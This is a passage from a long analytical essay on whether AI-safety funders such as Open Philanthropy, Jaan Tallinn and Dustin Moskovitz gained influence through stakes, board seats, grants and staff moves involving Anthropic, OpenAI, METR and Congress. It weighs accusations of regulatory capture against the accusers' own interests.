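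Anyone making this accusation has to show that a funder has a financial stake, that a policy would benefit that funder, and that the stake and the policy are connected. The stakes are not in doubt, since Tallinn and Moskovitz bought Anthropic shares in 2021, though Moskovitz and Tuna have since moved theirs into a nonprofit. The dispute is over whether the policies would benefit the funders and whether they are connected to the stakes.

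### Paying for staff in Congress

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Congress had few staff who understood AI, and US law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows who work in its offices. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows at one such nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and in Politico's view had effectively created the institute. Three senators led the work on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to have a government licence to work on advanced AI.

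Politico also documented closer ties. Luke Muehlhauser, Tallinn's preferred candidate for Anthropic's board, was by then one of its four directors and also Open Philanthropy's senior programme officer for AI policy. That spring, Open Philanthropy gave RAND, a large think tank, more than $15 million to spend at the discretion of its chief executive, Jason Matheny. In September Matheny joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and help choose its board. There was also a tie to OpenAI. Sam Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, in 2016, the year before Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI.

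Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought the funded experts would draw Congress's attention to extinction and away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy, where new rules would constrain companies immediately. She also thought a licensing system would entrench the few companies that could cope with it. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, objected to the arrangement because he thought fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has policy interests.

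Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said it was "misguided" to think that the organisation or its grantees were acting for money. He said Open Philanthropy had not played an active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not select for belief in long-term AI risk or send fellows to particular offices. He would not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that candidates need not share any worldview.

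Lazzaro (2023), summarising the investigation for Fortune, called the influence covert. That is only partly fair. Horizon listed its fellows and their host offices on its website, but a visitor to a senator's office would not have known who funded the adviser they met.

The main policy at issue, licensing, does not fit the charge well. Jeff Alstott of RAND had sent a licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staff and asked other recipients to keep it off the public internet because, RAND said, it was unfinished. Matheny also recommended licensing, as did Paul Scharre, a researcher at another think tank whose work Open Philanthropy had funded. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted licensing too, but Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Experts backed by safety funders' money were therefore promoting a rule that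 an Anthropic co-founder opposed, and neither Moskovitz nor Tallinn is known to have owned OpenAI shares.

Raji's complaint about attention is harder to answer, because a funder can change what legislators talk about without changing any bill. More than half a dozen sceptical researchers made similar complaints in Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. They were objecting to this influence over the agenda, so their objection would apply even if Moskovitz had never bought any shares.

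### Research money at the standards institute

Two months later, on 14 December, six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) with questions of their own (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023). NIST was setting up a US AI Safety Institute and planned to pay outside groups for research.

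In *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, Politico connected the letter to a planned partnership with RAND. The lawmakers criticised NIST for not announcing a competition for the grants, and complained that outside safety groups often "hide behind secrecy". According to a WIRED report that AIPressRoom reprinted, NIST said only that it would respond through the appropriate channels. Five days after the letter, NIST asked outside experts and companies for advice on testing standards, though WIRED could not tell whether the letter had prompted this. RAND had told Politico in October that strict guidelines kept funders from influencing its findings, and that it had reviewed Matheny's trusteeship for conflicts of interest.

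The lawmakers had a good case on procedure. An agency that gives public money to a think tank should let others compete for it, especially if the think tank's chief executive helps oversee a company whose products the research may cover. But failing to hold a competition is a common fault in government grantmaking, and it is weak evidence that the research would have favoured Anthropic.

### Sacks and the subpoenas

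On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. He was replying to a post in which Clark shared an essay about his own fear of where AI was heading. In May 2025 Sacks had said on the All-In podcast that losing control of AI and mass job losses were legitimate worries, but that Anthropic exaggerated them to pursue an agenda, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

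Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei also rejected it. Reid Hoffman, whose foundation had been one of OpenAI's first for-profit backers, took Anthropic's side (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). When Anthropic explained its donation to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safeguards, it wrote that effective rules would mean more scrutiny "of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models.

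While Sacks was accusing the company of lobbying for itself, OpenAI was asking about the charities' money. In the summer and autumn of 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The subpoenas were part of its legal fight with Elon Musk. On 19 August, a man delivered one of the first to the door of Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's only employee (Field, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, 2025).

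Encode, a group with three full-time staff, received nine requests for documents, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in full in *OpenAI #15*. Several concerned Musk, Meta or the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that Tallinn co-founded. The fifth was for the name of every Encode funder, with dates and amounts. The seventh was for all documents and communications about SB 53, a California bill requiring large AI companies to disclose more about safety and to protect whistleblowers. Encode was campaigning for the bill at the time.

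OpenAI's lawyer, Ann O'Leary, said the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers held shares in its competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. After California's governor signed SB 53, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote that Musk had never funded or spoken to the group, and that OpenAI was using its lawsuit with Musk to intimidate the bill's supporters. He also described a letter in which OpenAI asked the governor to exempt companies that do evaluation work with the federal government. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded that Encode had joined the litigation by filing a brief in support of Musk, and that lawyers routinely start with broad requests and then narrow them. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. Mowshowitz thought this denial was absurd, given the letter.

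OpenAI's suspicion about Musk had little basis. It linked one group's chairman to him partly because the chairman's house belonged to a company called Tesla Place, which its elderly owners had named after the street. But O'Leary's question had a better answer than OpenAI seems to have found. *Follow the Power*, in the newsletter amuseonx, reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn gives, recommended $516,000 for Encode in 2025. Encode therefore did have a backer, Tallinn, who owned a valuable stake in OpenAI's closest rival. The fund publishes its grants, so nobody needed a subpoena to learn of this one. The request for every message about SB 53 would have revealed much more about Encode's allies in the legislature than about its donors.

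### METR and the "Anthropic Network"

In September 2026 these accusations merged. On September 8, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation and warned that the industry was gambling with people's lives. Four days later, Amodei proposed that AI companies slow down together and give outside evaluators desks and badges in their offices. He suggested METR, a nonprofit that tests how dangerous AI models might be. Sacks, who had left his White House post, replied that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff" and that the companies wanted a cartel.

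The writer Kevin Bass described a self-reinforcing cycle in a post that drew nearly 5 million views. As Bass (2026) saw it:

1. Anthropic's rising share price makes Moskovitz's foundation richer.
2. The foundation supports METR, which judges Anthropic's models, and the Tarbell Center, which pays for journalism about AI.
3. The journalism frightens the public and creates demand for regulation, in which METR has a leading role.
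4. Fear and regulation make Anthropic more valuable, and the cycle starts again.

Moskovitz answered that the foundation held all the shares and that they brought him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, added that the shares had not gone to Coefficient, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Both replies address who owns the shares, but Bass's argument doesn't require anyone to profit personally, because a foundation that holds Anthropic shares can give more to its grantees as the company grows.

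According to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026), METR says it accepts no money from the companies it evaluates or their employees, though the companies give it free use of their models. It had raised $71 million in six months from funders that included the Packard Foundation, Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences. That range of donors makes Bass's claim that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" misleading. But the concern about investors remains, because Schmidt Sciences is the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, who invested in Anthropic's first round.

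The last step of the cycle is the weakest. Townhall, which agrees with Sacks, cited a CNBC report that Anthropic would name a backlash against AI as a risk in the documents for its stock market listing. A company can gain from some rules and still lose from public alarm, but if fear reliably raised Anthropic's value, it would be odd for the company to warn investors about it. Good Ventures could also survive without its Anthropic shares. Its latest available tax filing showed $10.1 billion in assets, and the shares were probably a small part of that at the time.

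In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was giving METR employee-like access. It wrote that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, so METR would not be the only evaluator. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR has questioned the methods in one of Anthropic's risk reports while agreeing that the risk was low. This doesn't show whether METR is independent, because a captured evaluator might have written the same thing as an honest one.

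The charge about journalism has a firmer financial basis. Coefficient has given Tarbell $3.7 million. Tarbell acknowledges that as of 2025 most of its funding came from Coefficient, but denies that donors control its reporting. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) questioned the independence of such organisations. In *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, Wilcox (2026) added that Tarbell had placed fellows at major news organisations, including the Guardian. Readers of those fellows' articles have a reasonable interest in knowing who funds the fellows.

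The newsletter amuseonx reported that the first three people to spread Coxon's post worked at Encode, the AI Policy Network and the AI Futures Project. It listed Survival and Flourishing Fund grants to Encode, the AI Futures Project and the AI Policy Institute, which has a similar name to the AI Policy Network. It concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone to post. People who campaign about AI risk for a living would have shared a warning like Coxon's anyway, and the post they shared was an attack on the company in which Tallinn had billions of dollars.

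### Would the rules help Anthropic?

Amodei published a more detailed proposal at the end of November 2026. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), it would require risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, testing by government or licensed outsiders, embedded evaluators, and a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. Officials could block a model's training as well as its release. All of these rules would apply to Anthropic, some of them before they applied to almost any other company.

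That doesn't settle who would gain, because a rule can burden everyone and still favour the largest companies. A $50 million audit would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with $50 billion in sales, but half the revenue of one with $100 million. Levine argued in 2023 that rules for frontier models would give small companies an advantage, since they would not have to comply. He was right about companies that stay small, but a start-up that wants to overtake Anthropic must eventually cross the threshold, and it would then face the full cost with much less money. Townhall also pointed out that Amodei's September essay proposed audits but did not mention product liability, which grows with the harm a product does and could cost Anthropic far more.

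A speed limit has less obvious effects. It could keep the companies in their present order, which would help the leader, but if it applied only at the frontier, companies further back could catch up. Sacks objected because he expected a "DMV for AI", with models waiting for approval while China moved ahead. He named DeepMind's Demis Hassabis as another supporter of the idea, and Altman had agreed to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. If these rules amount to regulatory capture, they would benefit several large companies, including some in which Tallinn and Moskovitz have no known stake.

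Limits on exporting advanced chips to China fit the charge better. Amodei has lobbied for them, and effective altruists tend to support them too, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The limits help Anthropic by hampering Chinese competitors, though they also help its American rivals. Amodei counts the policy among Anthropic's sacrifices, along with the company's refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. The funders' network and Anthropic both support the limits, and Anthropic probably gains from them, but many national security officials with no stake in Anthropic support them too.

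On other questions, groups that safety funders support have opposed Anthropic. In autumn 2026, someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Mowshowitz reported Calvin's objection that the bill would override significant parts of state AI law and seemed to make it very hard for the federal government to block an AI company's systems. Calvin's employer, Encode, had received money from Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. Calvin also criticised Anthropic's spending on computing power and its weakened safety policy, among other things. Amodei replied, citing Anthropic's support for SB 53 and its delay of Mythos.

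Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, makes nearly the opposite complaint to Sacks's. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported her claim that Coefficient won't fund her group, which wants to halt frontier development, "because they serve Anthropic's interests". (Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.) She and Sacks could both be partly right if the funders favoured rules that Anthropic can accept over rules it can't. Showing that they did would require comparing the grants they made with the ones they refused.

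Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, six years before Anthropic existed, and Tallinn started even earlier, so the shares can't explain why they first took up the cause. More likely, the same fear about AI led them to fund the charities and to back the company. Shared beliefs can still produce one-sided policy advice, and a large financial gain could make those beliefs harder to give up.

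Anthropic also has more direct ways to influence Congress. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* reports that the company is the main funder of Public First and the largest contributor to the 2025–26 campaign of Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced a federal AI bill in July 2026. Obernolte had signed the 2023 letter to NIST.

### What the accusers stand to gain

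Sacks is a venture capitalist, as Lee (2025) pointed out in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, and he was defending start-ups from regulation while advising the president on it. By the National Academies' definition, he had the same kind of conflict of interest that he saw at METR. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for customers and staff. By the time OpenAI's subpoenas became public, technology investors and AI companies had raised more than $100 million for Leading the Future, a political committee that fights AI regulation. That is over thirty times what Open Philanthropy set aside for the first Horizon fellows.

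The Trump administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic. In August 2026 a judge ordered the Pentagon to stop blacklisting the company, ruling that the blacklisting was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government, according to The Information's *U.S. Judge Orders Pentagon to Rescind Blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Raji and her allies had no comparable financial interest, but they wanted Congress to spend its limited time on other harms.

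These interests are reasons to check the accusers' claims, just as Moskovitz's shares are a reason to check his. Some of the accusers' claims are false or unsupported. Townhall says that Moskovitz led Anthropic's first funding round, but Tallinn led it. Hot Air says that Anthropic and its circle "directly" control the institutions that would carry out Amodei's plan, but it doesn't show that they control any of them. But Muehlhauser did hold a seat on Anthropic's board while he worked on AI policy grants, and Tallinn's fund did support Encode.

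## Did seats and shares give safety funders influence?

Defenders of the ties and many of their critics assume that a board seat or a stake gives its holder influence over a company. Influence can mean at least four powers: learning the company's plans, arguing about them, blocking them, and appointing or removing its leaders. Someone can have one of these powers without the others. For example, a board observer may know a lot about the company's plans but be unable to block them, and a small shareholder can vote but may know little more than the public does.

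The main ties formally gave their holders the powers listed below. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, replaced Karnofsky on OpenAI's board.

| Tie | Learn of plans | Argue | Block | Appoint or remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's seat at OpenAI, 2017–2021 | Yes | Yes | Only with other directors | One vote |
| Toner's seat at OpenAI, 2021–2023 | Yes | Yes | Only with other directors | One vote |
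| Muehlhauser's seat at Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Only with other directors | One vote of four in 2023 |
| Moskovitz's observer role at Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tallinn's shares in Anthropic | Little | Informally | No | A very small vote |
| FTX's shares in Anthropic | Little | Informally | No | No |

In practice, some of them had less power than this.

### Karnofsky's years on OpenAI's board

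Karnofsky joined the board to press for work on safety and governance. Moskovitz has since recalled that Altman offered the seat without bargaining, more as a friendly invitation. Young start-ups often give board seats to their larger backers.

A June 2015 email from Altman to Musk, an exhibit in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, supports this (The Verge, 2026). In it, Altman set out a plan for an AI lab and proposed Moskovitz as one of five people to govern it. Altman evidently wanted Moskovitz involved almost two years before Open Philanthropy's grant, so the $30 million may not have been the only way to gain a role at OpenAI.

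According to Moskovitz, Karnofsky made room for concerns about safety and governance and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. This describes an ability to argue for those concerns, but Moskovitz did not name a decision that Karnofsky blocked or changed.

Karnofsky was on the board when OpenAI made some of its most important decisions, including creating its for-profit arm and taking $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. A director worried about commercial pressure could have opposed these steps or asked for conditions. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in November 2018, testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about a structure built to resist pressure from investors, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), which suggests that someone had considered such conditions. Karnofsky may deserve some credit for that structure, since he has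 said that the grant's benefits lay in OpenAI's early governance. But no public record shows how he voted or what he asked for.

He left in 2021, the year his wife and her brother launched Anthropic. The most likely reason is that staying would have put the husband of a rival's president in OpenAI's confidential meetings.

Karnofsky invited Toner to replace him, according to EA Crux Project's *Helen Toner*, a wiki page. She had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy in 2016 and 2017, where she recommended grants for AI governance work. She then helped found Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which was launched with Open Philanthropy's money. If the wiki is right, Karnofsky had a say in who got the seat even though the three-year grant had ended, and this may have been the most consequential thing he did as a director. Toner owed her own duty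 as a director to OpenAI, not Open Philanthropy, and there is no evidence that her former employer told her how to vote.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

By November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked at the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive. *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, which records Sutskever's sworn testimony in October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit, describes in detail what they did.

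Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but thought it was not feasible while most directors were obviously friendly with him. Several directors then left in quick succession. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo for the three independent directors, which he began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". On 17 November, he and the three directors dismissed Altman and took Brockman off the board.

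Four votes is the smallest majority on a board of six, so Toner's vote was necessary. If Karnofsky's old seat had gone to an ally of Altman's, the vote would probably have been a tie. This is the clearest case in which the 2017 grant affected an important event at OpenAI, though through a successor whom Open Philanthropy did not control.

Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the dismissal was about a lack of trust, not AI safety, Fortune (2023) reported. The dismissal was not an attempt to slow OpenAI down. Trust and safety are related, though, since a board that can't believe its chief executive can't check what he says about safety. In her deposition for the trial, Toner called safety "deeply related" to OpenAI's original mission, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*.

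The trial testimony also suggests that board members could not even count on being told about the company's plans. Toner testified that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, and that she was used to the board not hearing about things (Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media*). She has also said publicly that Altman did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and she was increasingly unsure that the nonprofit's board had meaningful oversight of the for-profit company.

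Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision, and some of Sutskever's evidence was second-hand. He said that most or all of his screenshots came from Mira Murati, another OpenAI executive, and that he had not checked her claims with the people they concerned. But the problem with ChatGPT does not depend on the memo. ChatGPT was the most important product in the company's history, and a director worried about a race would have wanted to discuss it before the launch.

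The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if he did not return. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in effect, that this could be consistent with OpenAI's mission. Employees signed a letter threatening to leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary unless the whole board resigned. Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. He called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. Altman returned within days, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

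OpenAI depended on its researchers, who could go elsewhere. A funder who buys a director's vote gets a share of the board's legal authority, but the board can do much less with that authority if the staff and the main investor side with the chief executive.

The ties may have weakened Toner's position by making her criticism of OpenAI look like support for a competitor. In October 2023 she had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and at one point he supported asking her to leave. During Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer went through the connections. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky had run, and Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president.

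Sutskever also testified that on the weekend after the dismissal the board discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the directors and sounded excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. He was very unhappy about the idea and remembered Toner as the director who supported it most.

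His memory may be imperfect after two years, and he still had a financial stake in OpenAI, which he thought was probably paying his lawyers. If he is broadly right, people with ties to safety funders briefly came close to putting Anthropic's founders in charge of both companies. Even then, the decision depended on what the two companies' leaders wanted, and Open Philanthropy is not known to have had any part in it.

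The crisis left OpenAI's board with fewer people who had worked on AI risk. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, told the jury that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. About a year after the crisis, the company dissolved her team, which studied whether OpenAI was ready for more powerful AI.

The board seat at OpenAI gave Open Philanthropy a chance to make its views heard. The vote that came with the seat was later needed to dismiss Altman, who was reinstated five days later. There is no public evidence that the seat had a lasting effect on the company's direction.

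### Who controls Anthropic

The early investors never had comparable power at Anthropic. Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy left the board in 2024. Moskovitz was an observer and could only listen and argue. Tallinn has shares, but he says his influence declined as the company grew.

Anthropic's share structure leaves even a large investor with few votes. Tallinn owned 1.15% of the company in May 2026. Ordinary (Class A) shares together carry 49.9% of the votes on general matters. If his shares are ordinary, he has roughly 0.6% of the total vote on such matters.

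Two other groups, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders, hold most of the power. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five members with no financial interest in the company. The trust owns a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. The share carries no right to profits and generally no other voting rights.

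NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly. It would have to elect directors willing to do so, and remove any of its own directors who refused. OpenAI's board could fire its CEO directly, but its attempt to remove him in 2023 still failed, so the trust's power would also depend on whether Anthropic's employees accepted its decision.

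Several of the first trustees had close ties to safety funders. Matheny ran RAND, which Open Philanthropy funded. Paul Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy and once shared a house with Karnofsky. Zach Robinson had worked at Open Philanthropy before he ran Effective Ventures' American charity. Neil "Buddy" Shah had been a managing director of GiveWell, from which Open Philanthropy grew. The fifth, Kanika Bahl, ran Evidence Action, a global health charity that GiveWell recommended for funding.

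Through these ties, the funders had friends on the trust, but they had no right to appoint trustees. Anthropic chose the original trustees, who then chose their successors. Matheny and Christiano left the trust within a year.

Shah now chairs the trust, according to a Reuters report on KSL, and Anthropic has announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, as a trustee. In his newsletter, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the trust still looked like a body for good governance, not AI safety. This seems fair given the two trustees' backgrounds. Bernanke may be an excellent judge of whether managers are being honest, but he is less likely than Christiano to notice a flaw in a plan for controlling an AI system.

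The founders' power comes from a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. A company called Founder LLC holds the share. Financial Express explains that each of the seven co-founders has one vote on how to use it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the founders decides, so four people can outvote all the other shareholders combined. The share disappears once most of the founders have left.

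The trust's control over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules, which exempts it from having a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

### Can shareholders overrule the trust?

Mowshowitz read the prospectus that Anthropic filed for its stock market listing and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Press accounts of the prospectus make this plausible but do not confirm it. They confirm the founders' 50.1% and report that other employees will get a special class of share with votes on a few matters. They do not specify whether those matters include overruling the trust, or what majority that would require.

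It is plausible partly because a supermajority of stockholders has always been able to override the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers who helped to design the trust and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, said this power could act as a safeguard against the trustees. The required supermajority would grow over time, as the technology became more powerful and the commitment more important. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could end the trust.

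A simple example shows how the founders and employees might combine. Suppose that ending the trust required 75% of the votes and that the founders' 50.1% counted towards it. The founders would need about half of the remaining votes. A special class of employee votes could help them get there without asking outside investors. If the founders' share did not count on this question, the result could be completely different. (The 75% is only for illustration.)

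An older dispute about the trust involved similar details. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, AI Lab Watch, a site that follows AI companies' safety practices, complained that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the site later studied the company's charter as it stood before the listing. It concluded that the Class T stock would last until the trust chose to convert it, and that Anthropic could not strip the stock of its powers before then.

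That answers only part of the complaint, because protecting the share does not protect the trustees who control it. A separate Trust Agreement governs them. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, AI Lab Watch expected most of the stockholders' power over the trust to come from that agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

An override can be reasonable, because trustees can make mistakes and investors would be reluctant to give billions of dollars to a company that five people could wreck with no appeal. But the trust is supposed to be most useful when the founders and investors want something dangerous and profitable. If they can remove the trust, it may be able to delay a decision and force a public argument, but it can't reliably block the decision.

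### Two tests in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company must have as its models become more dangerous. The new version, which took effect on 24 February, dropped a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company instead promised to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports.

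A safety-minded investor would hope for a commitment like the old pledge, because it could restrain the company even when restraint hurt its business. No trustee or early investor is known to have blocked the change or won concessions on it. Tallinn and Moskovitz had no formal way to do either.

The change is weaker evidence about the trust, because the trustees may have agreed with it. Someone could support the new policy without caring about profits, on the reasonable argument that if the most careful company stops and the others continue, people who take fewer precautions will lead frontier development. The change shows that the trust was weak if the trustees opposed it and lost. If they supported it, it is little evidence about their power, though it does show that people chosen for their independence were willing to give up the pledge.

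The second test came with the listing in November. On 12 September, while his company was preparing to sell shares, Dario Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. Altman told Fortune the same day that OpenAI would not list in 2026 because it was "an ill-advised moment to go public". Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* called this a dig at a rival, since OpenAI had already indicated it was unlikely to be ready until 2027. Brad Gerstner, whose firm had co-led Anthropic's latest funding round, predicted that Anthropic would go ahead with the listing.

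Anthropic raised more than $80 billion on the day that Moskovitz, one of its first backers, called for it and its competitors to slow down. It could spend that money on going faster. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic had committed to letting evaluators work inside the company, but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

The listing is limited evidence about the funders' influence. Moskovitz's statement in the New York Times was about the pace of AI and did not ask Anthropic to cancel the listing. He made it when the shares were about to trade, so it is very unlikely to have been an attempt to stop the sale. He may have argued against the listing in private earlier, or welcomed it as a way to turn shares into charitable money. Gerstner correctly predicted the outcome, but this doesn't mean he caused it. Still, the listing is consistent with Tallinn's view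 that he could not make a company do something it did not want to do.

### Influence that leaves no public trace

Defenders can reply that a funder changes a company mainly through the people it introduces, the research it makes respectable and the practices that others come to expect, rather than through votes and vetoes. For example, a director could persuade a manager, without a vote or an announcement, to hire a good safety researcher who might then affect every later model.

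Some examples are consistent with safety funders having influence. Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, has returned as a board member of the OpenAI Foundation. Its chair, Bret Taylor, expects him to strengthen the work of the safety and security committee. The appointment of an expert friendly to OpenAI's critics, years after its board crisis, shows that the company has not shut out people from the funders' circle. Anthropic's offer to let outside evaluators work in its offices also follows ideas that safety funders have supported.

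Both companies had their own reasons to do these things, so it is hard to tell whether the funders influenced them. Christiano already worked at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy made its grant, and his reputation probably mattered more than any funder's recommendation. Anthropic's founders cared about safety before Tallinn invested. Showing influence would require a case in which a funder's argument led a company's leaders to act against their initial inclination.

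Companies can also influence safety funders in private. A donor who hears every week why a faster release is necessary may come to believe it, and the change would not appear in any minutes.

Some records would help settle the dispute. OpenAI's board minutes from 2017 to 2021 would show whether Karnofsky objected to anything and whether a plan changed afterwards. Open Philanthropy's annual reviews of the grant, if it wrote them, should contain the examples that he and Moskovitz have not given in public. Early drafts of policies would be especially useful, because the final versions can't show who asked for which clause.

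Anthropic's Trust Agreement would show who can overrule the trustees and by what majority. The trust's correspondence about the February policy would show whether Anthropic consulted the trustees while the pledge could still be saved or told them after it had decided. The best evidence on claims about hiring would come from the researchers, who could say who first suggested that they apply, what work they would otherwise have done, and whether a manager ever delayed or changed a model because of their findings.

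## Staff moves between funders and AI companies

Several people have worked for both a safety funder and a frontier AI company, and some have held roles at both at once. Movement between an organisation and the companies it judges or tries to influence is often called a revolving door. A funder's staff decide which researchers, evaluators and critics get money, so a company that might later hire those staff has an interest in their decisions.

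### Who moved

The table lists public moves and double roles that the people involved or their employers have described.

| Person | Role at a safety funder | Other roles | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catherine Olsson | Senior programme associate for AI risk, Open Philanthropy | Google Brain and OpenAI, beforehand | At Open Philanthropy by April 2019, left in 2021 |
| Nick Beckstead | Programme officer, Open Philanthropy, then head of the FTX Future Fund | AI policy nonprofits, afterwards | Left Open Philanthropy in 2021 |
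| Luke Muehlhauser | Head of AI governance and policy grants, Open Philanthropy | Director of Anthropic, at the same time | Left Anthropic's board in May 2024 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Co-founder and former head, Open Philanthropy | Director of OpenAI, at the same time; later the Carnegie Endowment, then Anthropic | OpenAI 2017–2021, Carnegie April 2024, Anthropic January 2025 |
| Joe Carlsmith | Researcher and senior advisor, Open Philanthropy | Anthropic, afterwards | Left on 31 October 2025 to start in mid-November |

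Catherine Olsson moved from industry to philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's Levine (2019) introduced her in a list of new staff. *Catherine Olsson ’08* (Collins 2020), a profile in her old school's magazine, mentioned her earlier work at Google Brain and OpenAI.

Some people who leave safety funders go to nonprofits instead of AI companies. Some of the Future Fund's team later worked for AI companies, but Beckstead, who ran it, did not. According to his personal page, *About Me*, he became policy lead at the Center for AI Safety and then founded the Secure AI Project. Two of Carlsmith's colleagues also left Open Philanthropy in 2025 to join nonprofits. Tom Davidson went to Forethought and Lukas Finnveden went to Redwood Research. Five well-known people are too few to show how often funders' staff move to AI companies, and less publicized moves are easy to miss.

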